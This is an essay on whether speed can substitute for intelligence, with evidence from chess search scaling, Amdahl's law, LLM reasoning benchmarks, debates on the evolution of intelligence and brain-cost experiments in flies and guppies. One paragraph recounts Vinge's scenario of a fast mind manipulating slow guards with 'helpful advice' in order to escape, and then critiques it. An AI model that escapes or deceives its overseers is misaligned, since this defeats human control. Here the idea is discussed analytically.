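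A million-fold speed-up lets a chess program search only about eight half-moves deeper, but that greatly improves its play. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that each extra half-move of search adds about 200 Elo points on average, so 7.8 half-moves would add about 1,550. That would raise a program from the level of an average club player, about 1,500, to about 3,050, well above Garry Kasparov's best rating of 2,851.

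The history of chess programs gives a similar figure. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which their computing power grew by a factor of 100 million. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of about 242 points, so a million-fold increase would correspond to about 1,452. The Deep Blue team had assumed 200 points per tenfold increase when planning the machine that beat Kasparov. But programmers also improved their software over those decades, so computing power may not account for the whole gain.

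Braun's results don't have this problem, because the network stays the same and only the amount of search changes.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each tenfold increase in search adds less than the one before. The two largest searches ran several lines of play at once and so lost a little strength, which may explain part of the decline. Still, the last increase added 137 points, much less than the historical average of 242, so that average is a poor guide to how much an already strong program will gain from more search. Chess is also unusually favourable to search, because the rules are exact and the program can test a move without waiting for anything outside itself.

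### Work that has to wait

Most research involves waiting, for instance for cells to grow. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job:

$$G = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

Here *w* is the share of the original time spent waiting, *s* is the factor by which thinking speeds up, and *G* is the factor by which the whole project speeds up. Suppose a ten-year project spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments. If the researchers think ten times faster, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. If they think 100 times faster, the gain is 4.8, and at a million times faster it is still just under 5, because the project has to wait two years for the experiments.

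Even a little waiting can greatly delay a very fast mind. If the millennium of work that Bostrom fits into one working day included a single year-long experiment, it would take a year and about nine hours. His claim holds for work that needs nothing from the outside world, such as most pure mathematics.

A fast researcher could reduce the waiting time by spending centuries of thought on choosing the best experiment, running several at once, or replacing some with computer simulations. If this halved the waiting time in the ten-year project, the limit would rise from 5 times faster to 10. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence would have less of an advantage where design and modelling cannot replace physical experiments. How often they can varies by field and has to be determined empirically. Recognising which experiments are unnecessary also takes ability as well as time.

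### More computing and faster computing

The chess results show gains from more computing, though people often describe them as gains from speed. Braun measures thinking by the number of searches, so a faster computer finishes sooner without playing any better. He estimates that 100,000 searches take less than five seconds. On hardware a million times slower, the same program would need up to 58 days per move to play equally well. A faster chip doesn't add capability as defined here, because the definition sets time limits aside, but it helps in practice because people won't wait that long for a move.

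Adding more chips also increases total computing, but it is not the same as making each step faster. Braun's program can explore 16 lines of play at once, but it has to choose each line before it knows the results of the other 15. With 1,000 searches per move, exploring lines in parallel made matches about eleven times faster and lowered the program's strength by about 45 Elo points, a difference small enough to be chance. With only 100 searches per move, the estimated loss was 235 points, because the program had too few searches left to make up for its uninformed choices.

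For some problems, extra chips hardly help. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku as an example. A large set of easy puzzles may need as much total computing as one hard puzzle. More processors can fill in the easy ones in parallel, but in the hard one each number depends on the others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of steps. A fast mind would therefore help more with the hard puzzle than MegaEarth's enormous population, which would be useful for the easy ones.

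Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network can solve it with a manageable number of components and a number of layers that grows very slowly with the problem's size. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the size, for example, going from 1,000 items to a million only doubles it. Other problems are inherently serial, such as predicting the pattern in a row of cells that turn on or off at each step according to eight simple rules. Nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the pattern after a million steps, so a computer has to work through the steps in order. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting the motion of many colliding objects, planning a long series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial.

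Their hypothesis depends on the widely held but unproven belief that some of the problems computers can solve in a reasonable time are of this kind. Liu and colleagues also point out that it applies to the hardest cases. Many everyday cases may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer is often good enough. For problems in which the number of possibilities grows very quickly, like the on-off switches, the total amount of computing matters more than whether the steps run in order, and neither a fast mind nor a large population gets very far with them.

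### Language models that reason for longer

Liu and colleagues' argument helps explain why language models do better when they reason in writing. A model performs a fixed number of serial steps for each token, and writing out intermediate results gives it more steps. But Liu and colleagues also prove that a diffusion model built on a network of fixed depth cannot solve inherently serial problems in general, even with infinitely many rounds of revision.

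The gains from longer reasoning can also run out. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 42 with low reasoning effort and 46 with both high and extra-high effort, to the nearest whole point.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did better with no reasoning effort and the adapter that preserves its earlier reasoning than with maximum reasoning effort in the Standard harness. Better memory therefore helped more than extra reasoning. Similarly, a person who thinks for an hour and remembers what they have worked out can do better than one who thinks for ten hours but keeps forgetting.

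Extra computing also allows a model to make many attempts at a problem. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests running ten fast models side by side and using another to pick the best answer, which might match a single model ten times larger, but warns that the benefit disappears if the attempts are too similar. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, AI systems solved two problems within a fixed budget and five across all attempts, though some of the additional attempts may have used different methods as well as more computing.

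More attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A computer can check a formal proof, but choosing the best of ten business plans takes much of the skill needed to write a good one. More attempts also don't help with a problem that the model never solves. GPT-5 failed every attempt at some of METR's tasks, and a faster GPT-5 that tried them in the same way would probably fail them too, but sooner.

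### Deadlines and contests

When time is limited, a faster mind can succeed where an equally skilled but slower one fails. If a town has one day to evacuate before a flood and planning the routes normally takes a week, a planner who works fifty times faster finishes in less than four hours, soon enough to save people. Working 10,000 times faster would not improve that plan, but the planner could use the extra time to look for a better one.

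In a contest, even a tiny advantage in speed can decide the result. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. A trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades. Another example is a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors. It uses a high-speed camera to see which shape the human hand is forming, then makes the winning shape before the person can notice the delay. The robot needs very little intelligence to do this, while even a superintelligence that had to choose without seeing the hand would win only a third of the time against a human who chooses at random.

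Vinge argues that fast minds would be hard to control. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. With years to plan for every few minutes of theirs, the prisoner could probably come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape. The example shows that speed could matter even if the prisoner were no cleverer than the guards. But it also assumes that the prisoner can use the extra time well. The wait between the guards' replies might feel like years, and the prisoner would learn nothing new about them in the meantime. Guards who answered only yes or no, or never answered at all, would give even a very fast mind little information to plan with.

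### Speed in place of ability

Braun's experiments directly test whether speed can make up for lower quality. He trained a small network to imitate the play of one about 13 times its size. When each used 64 searches per move, the small network was 291 Elo points weaker. It ran faster, so it could do 186 searches in the time the larger one took to do 64, which reduced the gap to 166 points. It matched the larger network only when it did 850 searches, about 13 times as many as its opponent.

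Speed did make up for the small network's lower ability, but it took about 13 searches for each one its opponent ran. The small network would have needed hardware 4.6 times faster than its opponent's to do that many searches in the same time. Speed could close the gap because both networks played by the same rules and used the same kind of search, and the smaller one already played reasonable chess. More speed would not be enough for a program without the rules for moving the pieces to catch up.

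Extra speed may also favour the better player. In a separate test, another small network trailed its larger teacher by 176 points when both used 25 searches per move, and by 258 when both used 250. Braun concludes that deeper search exploited the better network's judgement instead of compensating for the weaker network's errors. The teacher had a known weakness, so the exact gaps may not apply to other programs. If the same is true outside chess, faster hardware would widen the gap between strong and weak systems that both use it.

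In general, speed can replace ability when a mind already has a method that improves with more steps, can recognise a better answer, and has all the information it needs. The speedup needed may be a factor of 13, or more than any hardware could supply. Speed cannot replace an ability that the method never produces. For example, people with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes, although their other abilities are normal. Bostrom uses such cases to argue that some talents depend on specialised brain circuits and not just on general processing power. Playing the tune in slow motion would give the listener more time to process it, but would not supply the missing circuit.

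A fast mind might get around this limit by designing a better mind. Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a speed superintelligence could use its extra centuries to work out how to build a quality superintelligence. Vinge similarly allows that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. A dog could not do the rewiring itself, but a human-level mind might. It would have to test its designs, however, and a training run that took three months of outside time would last 250,000 years for a mind running a million times faster than a person.

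## Whether species need intelligence to succeed

The idea that a fast mind might design a better one matters mainly because people expect greater intelligence to bring greater success. They often point to humans, the most intelligent species, who now farm, mine and build on much of the Earth. But almost every other species survives with little or no intelligence, and several biologists have cited this to question how much intelligence matters.

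### Four ways to count success

The usual measures of success for a lineage (an ancestor and its descendants) are how long it lasts, how many individuals it has, its biomass and its number of species. Biologists generally measure biomass, the amount of living matter, by the carbon it contains. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate that all life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon.

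| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 times |
| Bacteria | 70 | 1,200 times |
| Fungi | 12 | 200 times |
| Arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and relatives) | About 1.2 | 20 times |
| Fish | 0.7 | 12 times |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 1.7 times |
| Humans | 0.06 | 1 |
| Antarctic krill (one species) | 0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | 0.12 times |
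| Wild birds | 0.002 | 0.03 times |

The figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a tenth of it is more than 100 times the human figure. About 90% of bacterial biomass lies deep underground, where cells live very slowly and may take thousands of years to replace themselves. Even without these cells, the bacteria on land and in the sea have about 150 times the biomass of humans.

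Plants have the most biomass, but other groups lead by other measures. Nematodes, tiny roundworms, outnumber all other animals while making up only about 1% of animal biomass. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* estimates that the soil alone holds 10¹⁹ arthropods, more than a billion for every person, and that over 95% of them are mites and springtails. Insects have the most named species, about a million. Bacteria may have far more species, but *Biodiversity restated* quotes estimates for bacteria and archaea (similar single-celled organisms) that range from a million to 10²³. Bacteria have also lasted the longest, more than 3 billion years, compared with about 300,000 years for *Homo sapiens*.

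These comparisons are unfair to humans in one respect, because they set one species against enormous groups of species. If bacteria and archaea have only a million species, the average species contains about 77,000 tonnes of carbon. Humans contain 60 million tonnes, nearly 800 times as much. By biomass, humans are among the most successful species, roughly equal to Antarctic krill.

Another possible measure of success is influence on other life, and humans stand out by it. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals have about a seventh of the biomass they had before the large mammals began dying out some 50,000 years ago, and that the total mass of plants has halved since civilisation began. But organisms don't need brains to have a large influence on other life. *Bacteria Are the Cake* (Harvard Magazine, 2003) explains that bacteria and archaea sustain the cycles of carbon, nitrogen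 and sulphur that keep the planet habitable.

### Mayr's argument

In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, Mayr reasons roughly as follows:

1. As many as 50 billion species may have lived on Earth.
2. Traits that natural selection favours, such as eyes, have evolved scores of times independently.
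3. High intelligence, the kind that can found a civilisation, has evolved only once.
4. Either selection does not favour high intelligence, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.
5. In both cases, it is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet that has life.

To support the third premise, he follows the human line through the tree of life. Bacteria and their relatives were the only life on Earth for 2 billion years and formed perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, none of which became intelligent. Cells with a nucleus later gave rise to fungi, plants and animals. Only one of the 60 to 80 early animal lineages led to high intelligence. Within that lineage, only the vertebrates developed it, and among vertebrates, only one of about 24 orders of mammals did.

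The total of 50 billion is a guess. Mayr starts from 30 million living species and an average lifespan of 100,000 years per species. If there had always been 30 million, more than a trillion species would have lived in 3.8 billion years, so his figure implies that far fewer species existed at a time in the past. The exact number hardly matters, but it is a bigger problem that species are not independent tests of whether intelligence evolves. Fungi have no nerve cells, so we can learn very little from millions of unintelligent fungal species about whether an animal that already has a large brain will become intelligent.

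Mayr writes that high intelligence may be "not at all favored by natural selection, contrary to what we would expect", and that millions of species get along fine without it. He gives more attention to how hard it is to acquire. Brains use a great deal of energy, and he reports a suggestion that human ancestors had to leave the trees completely before large brains could evolve, because mothers needed their arms free to carry helpless babies whose brains were still growing.

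Sagan wrote that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr quoted this without the first four words and replied that life on Earth refutes it, since bacteria, fungi and plants would have become smart if smartness were better. The omission matters because an organism with a larger brain has to feed it, so other things are not equal.

Later writers have made Mayr's claims stronger. In *The Astrobiological Cat*, the biologist Predrag Slijepcevic says Mayr claimed that being stupid is more advantageous than being smart, and that clever species endanger themselves with inventions such as nuclear weapons. Neither claim is in the 1995 exchange, although Mayr does say there that civilisations are always short-lived. In Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?*, the anthropologist Irven DeVore says Mayr considered six of the eight conditions for successful contact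 with aliens "highly improbable". In his own table, Mayr rates only one of the six, the evolution of high intelligence, "highly improbable" and the other five "improbable".

### Gould on bacteria and progress

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked a different idea, that evolution tends to produce ever more complex creatures. His 1996 book *Full House* develops an argument he had already made in Scientific American and in *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995). He argued that life had to begin near a "left wall", the simplest possible form of life. From there, some lineages could become more complex but none could become much simpler, so complexity would have spread even if it brought no advantage.

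In a small example, 16 lineages all start at the wall, which is level 0. In each round, half the lineages at every level move up one level and half move down one. Lineages at level 0 cannot move down, so half of them stay there.

| Round | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
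| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |

The average rises and the most complex lineage reaches level 4, although lineages are equally likely to move up or down wherever both are possible. The most common level is still 0. Gould argues that bacteria have always held the equivalent position in the history of life, and that people see progress because they look only at the few lineages farthest from the wall. He adds that all organisms were single-celled for five-sixths of life's history.

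Gould's argument is a good reason not to treat the existence of humans as evidence that evolution aims at intelligence, but it does not show that complexity never helps. Bacteria could still be the most common form of life even if selection pushed a few lineages towards greater complexity, because bacteria can live in places where elephants cannot. The online essay *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* also accuses him of misrepresenting other biologists as naive believers in progress. Even if this is true, it does not weaken his argument about the wall.

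Gould says that natural selection enlarged the human brain for a few reasons to do with life on the African savannas. Reading and writing came much later, as by-products of that enlargement. He calls such by-products spandrels, after the triangular spaces left over between the arches that hold up a dome. On this view, some aspects of human intelligence helped our ancestors survive, but much of what impresses people about it played no part in its origin.

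### Sagan's reply and the cleverness of other animals

Sagan accepted that evolution does not plan ahead, but objected that Mayr was counting only one route to intelligence. He argued that SETI needs only the "functional equivalent" of humans, meaning any creature that can build and operate a radio telescope. It might live in the sea and look nothing like a person. Each route could be unlikely, but there might be many. For example, if there were a thousand independent routes, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is almost 10%.

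Other animals provide some support for this. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) points out that crows use tools, and that wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes can follow another animal's gaze. Octopuses also use tools, although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm with very little intelligence. Biologists use the term convergence for the separate evolution of similar abilities in distantly related lineages. The paper also cites a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other species.

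The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that something like human intelligence was bound to evolve, because separate lineages often evolve similar traits. The biologist Jerry Coyne replies in *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011) that human intelligence evolved only once, like feathers or elephants' trunks. He attributes Conway Morris's view to religious faith, though the view's origin has no bearing on whether it is true.

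Whether a trait is unique can depend on how narrowly it is described. Feathers evolved once, but powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Similarly, intelligence has evolved several times if it means solving new problems or using tools, but only once if it means building a civilisation. That holds even by Sagan's generous standard, which would accept any creature with a radio telescope. The evidence from crows and octopuses shows that the early stages of intelligence are fairly easy to reach, but not that the later ones are.

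The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has looked for human-like intelligence in places where evolution ran separately. According to Gizmodo's *Failure of the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis*, he asks why Madagascar, after millions of years apart from Africa, has lemurs instead of advanced apes, and why New Zealand has no super-intelligent giant birds. These cases count against the idea that animals left to themselves tend to evolve human intelligence. They are weaker evidence that it can't evolve elsewhere, because islands have fewer species and less room than continents. In *Children of time*, Mussini (2023) questions whether human-like intelligence is a one-off and notes that intelligence is recent in geological terms. If intelligent animals evolved late, there has not been much time for a second civilisation to develop.

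### A sample of one planet

Sagan also used Mayr's own numbers to argue against him. If each species has a one-in-50-billion chance of developing high intelligence, a planet produces 50 billion species, and the chances are independent, then at least one species will develop it on about 63% of such planets. High intelligence could therefore be common among planets even if it is extremely rare among species. Sagan argued that he could generalise from life on Earth if Mayr could, and the one inhabited planet that anyone has studied did produce a technological species. If nobody may generalise from a single case, the one-in-50-billion argument fails too. Mayr answered that there was no evidence that other Earth-like planets have large numbers of species.

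However, Earth is a biased sample. People could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence appeared, so they would find it on their own planet whether it evolves on most planets or on one in a trillion.

The time intelligence took to appear on Earth is not a reliable guide to how likely it was to appear. For example, intelligence might depend on a single chance event, equally likely at any moment, on planets that stay habitable for 10 billion years. If the event takes 100 billion years on average, it happens in time on about 9.5% of planets. If it takes a trillion years on average, it happens in time on about 1%. On the planets where it does happen in time, it comes after about 4.9 billion years on average in the first case and 5.0 billion in the second. Observers would therefore see almost the same history in both cases, even though their existence was nearly ten times less likely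 in the second.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used this kind of selection to argue that intelligent life is rare. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. He saw no reason for intelligence to take about as long to evolve as a star takes to burn out, since the two processes have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, humans should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. Carter preferred the explanation that it usually takes far longer. In that case most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it after a large part of the available time has passed.

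He proposed that evolution has to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the life of the star. Other steps are easy and happen quickly enough to ignore. For *n* hard steps in a row, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. It follows that on planets where all the steps happen before time *T* runs out, the average time of the last one is:

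$$\bar{t} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,T$$

| Number of hard steps | Average arrival, as a share of the available time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |

Carter thought there were one or two hard steps because humans arrived about halfway through the Sun's life. Later models suggest that life on Earth, or at least its land plants, will die out much sooner, in about 1 to 1.9 billion years. In that case, humans arrived after 71% to 82% of the available time, which would fit two to five steps. A single arrival time can't fix the number precisely because the formula gives only an average.

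Mills and colleagues collected the steps that different writers have proposed. The five most popular are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The model predicts that hard steps will be spread roughly evenly through time, and these five are. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. This is some evidence for Carter's model, although people chose the list knowing the history it was supposed to explain.

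### Why some events happened only once

The case for hard steps depends heavily on the belief that certain evolutionary events happened only once because they were improbable. Longrich (2019), in *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life*, reasons this way about complex cells, photosynthesis and intelligence. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations for an event that appears to have happened only once.

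An event may seem unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of algae and plants took in bacteria that could photosynthesise, and they became a permanent part of its cells. Biologists long treated this event as unique, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar bacteria separately about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species of the amoeba are known to photosynthesise, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists today would probably not know that it had happened twice.

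The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler tried to rule out such losses by considering only traits that depend on many genes, because these are unlikely to disappear without leaving a trace in later generations. But this safeguard doesn't work if the whole lineage dies out.

The other explanation is that the first lineage to acquire a trait stops others from acquiring it. Early photosynthetic organisms may have used up the opportunities for rivals, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had first formed. Modern humans may also have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, though biologists still debate this. If they did, one of two species with human-like intelligence recently removed the other. Sagan made the same point about civilisations. Europeans destroyed the Aztec civilisation, so nobody can know whether the Aztecs would eventually have built radio telescopes.

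Mills and colleagues also offer a reason for humanity's late arrival that doesn't involve luck. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. The atmosphere did not reliably reach these levels until about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth only during the last 9% of its history, however easily intelligence evolves. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a particular reason for such a delay.

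A lack of oxygen explains why no species was building cities 2 billion years ago, but not why it took another 400 million years after there was enough oxygen. That delay is short compared with the age of the Earth, but long enough that the last step could still have been hard. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model, and they propose testing it with telescopes that can analyse the air of distant planets. If oxygen is common on older Earth-like planets, the early steps were probably not very hard. Signs of alien technology would be evidence about how hard the last step was.

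### Whether rarity means uselessness

High intelligence may be useful to the species that has it even if it is extremely rare. Mayr remarked that other species get along fine without intelligence, but many also get along fine without eyes, which he himself used as an example of a trait that selection favours. Bacteria, plants and fungi have no eyes, and together they make up more than 95% of the living matter in Bar-On and colleagues' census.

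The comparison between humans and bacteria is misleading because natural selection works mainly on differences between members of the same population. A crow that remembers where it hid its food competes with forgetful crows. If remembering helps it raise more chicks, selection favours better memory in crows, however many bacteria there are. A trait that is unnecessary for success in general can therefore still be a great advantage to a particular animal.

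The number of times a trait has evolved depends on how often it appears and how often selection then preserves it. Suppose a million lineages could develop some trait. If it appears in one in a million of them and selection always keeps it, the expected number of successes is one. If it appears in one in a hundred but selection keeps it only once in 10,000 times, the expected number is also one. The trait is valuable but hard to acquire in the first case, and easy to acquire but usually not worth having in the second. Mayr was right to leave both explanations open, because both can produce the same number of successes.

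The history of the human lineage is better evidence. Mayr says that the human brain began to expand less than 3 million years ago, and Gould attributes its large size to selection. An organ that uses so much energy is unlikely to have kept growing for so long unless it helped its owners to leave more descendants, whether by finding food, cooperating or attracting mates. Greater intelligence was therefore probably useful to those ancestors in those conditions, but this does not show that it would have helped a lizard or a sponge, or that it will help humans to last as long as bacteria have.

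Slijepcevic rejects the premise that successful organisms lack intelligence. He counts bacteria as intelligent because they sense their surroundings, exchange genes and transform the planet, and he reports that some biologists define intelligence as "integrated problem solving". But this definition is so broad that almost everything alive counts as intelligent, and intelligence can no longer explain why one lineage does better than another.

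Slijepcevic also applies the argument to AI. He associates Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil with the view that machine intelligence will soon overtake human intelligence and become a superior form of life. Kurzweil predicts that machines will turn the Earth into a giant computer by 2099. Slijepcevic replies that bacteria have been carrying out natural computation on a planetary scale for billions of years. His examples show that a more intelligent species is not necessarily more successful by every measure. But the success of bacteria does not mean that a species is safe when it has to compete with a more intelligent one. About half of all large land mammal species died out between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and Bar-On and colleagues report that human activity contributed to their extinction.

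## What larger brains and better learning cost and gain

Mayr gave the brain's energy use as one reason why high intelligence is so rare. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the energy in a day's food, according to *From fossils to mind*, a survey of how the brain evolved. For someone who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day, that is 420 kilocalories, used mostly for sending signals between neurons and keeping the neurons ready to fire. In other primates, the brain accounts for about 9% of the body's resting energy use.

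A child's brain uses an even larger share of the body's energy than an adult's, taking more than 60% of resting energy when the connections between neurons are forming fastest. Human children also grow more slowly in these years than young apes and depend on adults for longer. Parents who must feed each child for many years can raise fewer of them. Natural selection therefore favours a larger brain only if its benefits make up for the extra food, slower growth and smaller families.

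### Brain, gut and fat

Evidence available in 1995 suggested that large-brained mammals, including humans, use no more energy at rest than other mammals of their size. Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis*, reasoned that if the brain used more energy, some other organ had to use less. The liver and gut use about as much energy for their weight as the brain does, and the human gut is unusually small. A small gut is enough only for food that is easy to digest, such as meat. On this hypothesis, a better diet let our ancestors' guts shrink, which freed energy for their brains.

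The hypothesis does not explain why larger brains were useful. Aiello, in *Brains and guts in human evolution*, calls the new diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth and says it need not have been a "prime mover". Better food provided enough energy for a large brain, but something else had to make a large brain an advantage.

In 2011, Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested the idea in 100 mammal species and found no correlation between brain size and gut size, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. Species with larger brains tended to have less fat, which *Big brains explained* (Potts, 2011) describes as the typical trade-off in mammals. Fat and brains may be alternative ways to survive a food shortage, since an animal can live off its reserves or find something else to eat.

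Humans do not fit that pattern, because they have large brains and plenty of fat. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) found that people had a higher percentage of body fat than the other apes and used more energy per day. Isler and van Schaik (2006), in *Metabolic costs of brain size evolution*, had already linked larger brains to higher resting energy use. Both results weaken Aiello and Wheeler's argument, because if an animal can use more energy in total, none of its organs has to shrink.

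Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, looked for trade-offs within the human body by measuring the brains, organs, muscle and fat of 70 young women of South Asian ancestry. They estimated that greater investment in the brain had an effect of −0.41 on muscle and other organs, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.13 to 0.23. A negative effect is consistent with a trade-off, but the interval includes zero. The estimate for fat, −0.56, was even less certain (−2.46 to 2.28). They left out the gut because its movements blur the scans, so the trade-off between brain and gut that Aiello and Wheeler proposed remains untested in living people.

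### Fruit flies bred to learn

A difference between species could have many causes besides their brains. Breeding experiments are better evidence, because researchers can select for one ability and see what else changes. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) let flies choose between two foods to lay their eggs on, one containing quinine, a bitter chemical. Several hours later, the researchers offered the same foods without quinine. Flies that still avoided the previously bitter food contributed more offspring to the next generation. The experiment ran for 51 generations, and from about the fifteenth, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the food that had been bitter. They also did better with foods that were new to them.

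Since the flies could evolve to learn better within a few months, it is puzzling that they had not already done so in the wild. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from the populations bred for learning competed less well than larvae from ordinary populations, which may explain why. The researchers crossed the selected populations with each other to check for inbreeding, but the disadvantage remained. The larvae had not been through the learning task, so the disadvantage came from having the ability rather than using it.

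Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that breeding flies for learning also harmed the adults, which lived 15% less long on average. They then tested flies that other researchers had bred for long life, and these learned almost 40% less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that adapted to a poor diet over many generations became worse at learning.

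Better learning does not always have such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long as other wasps and produced as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning gradually returned to normal once the researchers stopped selecting for it. *The quick are the dead* mentions another experiment, in which male worms bred to learn smells survived less well but fathered more offspring. Selection could favour such males even though they die sooner.

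### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected for brain size itself in guppies, a small tropical fish. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first. They kept the offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains for their body size and of the 20% with the smallest. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in size by 9%, while their bodies were the same size.

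Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) describe in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* how they tested learning in female guppies. They put a card with two symbols at one side of the tank and a card with four at the other, and always placed food beside the same number. Then they showed the cards without food and noted which side the female swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. But the large-brained lines also had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and their first broods were 19% smaller. In guppies, at least, brain and gut size traded off as Aiello and Wheeler had predicted.

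The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the large-brained fish were better learners. They suggested that these fish might have been hungrier or might have liked the card with four symbols. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that every fish had eaten each day, and that untrained fish from the same populations showed no significant difference in their preferences. These are good answers to those objections, but one test cannot establish a general advantage in learning.

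Later tests gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a harder test, in which 96 females had to relearn the rewarded choice each time it switched. By then the difference in brain size had grown to about 15%, and the large-brained fish had about 12% more neurons, but brain size did not predict how they learned. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted similar experiments on mammals.

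### Guppies among predators

Large-brained fish could largely make up for smaller broods by living long enough to have more of them. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put 800 guppies, half with large brains and half with small, in each of six artificial streams. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies, to every stream and counted the survivors each week. The table gives the estimated share still alive 13 weeks after the predators arrived.

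| Sex | Small-brained | Large-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males | 40.0% | 38.3% |

Large-brained females were 15% more likely to survive, while the difference between the males could easily be due to chance. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that a larger brain helped both sexes avoid the predator, but large-brained males lost the benefit because they were also more colourful and so easier to see. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, selection for a useful trait also produced a harmful one.

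By a rough calculation, if every brood were 19% smaller and 15% more mothers survived to breed, large-brained females would produce 0.81 × 1.15 = 0.93 times as many young as small-brained ones. To produce as many, they would need a survival advantage of about 23%. The real balance could differ, since the researchers measured only the size of first broods, in safe tanks. But the example shows how an animal can learn better, escape predators more often and still leave fewer descendants.

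In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal and two colleagues reported in 2019 that large-brained guppies in tanks without predators died 22% sooner than small-brained ones. Whether a larger brain helps or harms a guppy can therefore depend on where it lives.

### New surroundings and extinction

People have moved many species around the world, so biologists can study how animals cope with unfamiliar places. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 introductions of birds to new regions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also more often invented new ways of feeding, which suggests that they succeeded because their behaviour was flexible.

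*Smart Moves* found the same pattern among amphibians and reptiles in six of the world's seven major regions. In Australasia the species with smaller brains did better, possibly because food was scarce there. An earlier study that Kotrschal and colleagues cite found no such advantage for large-brained fish species.

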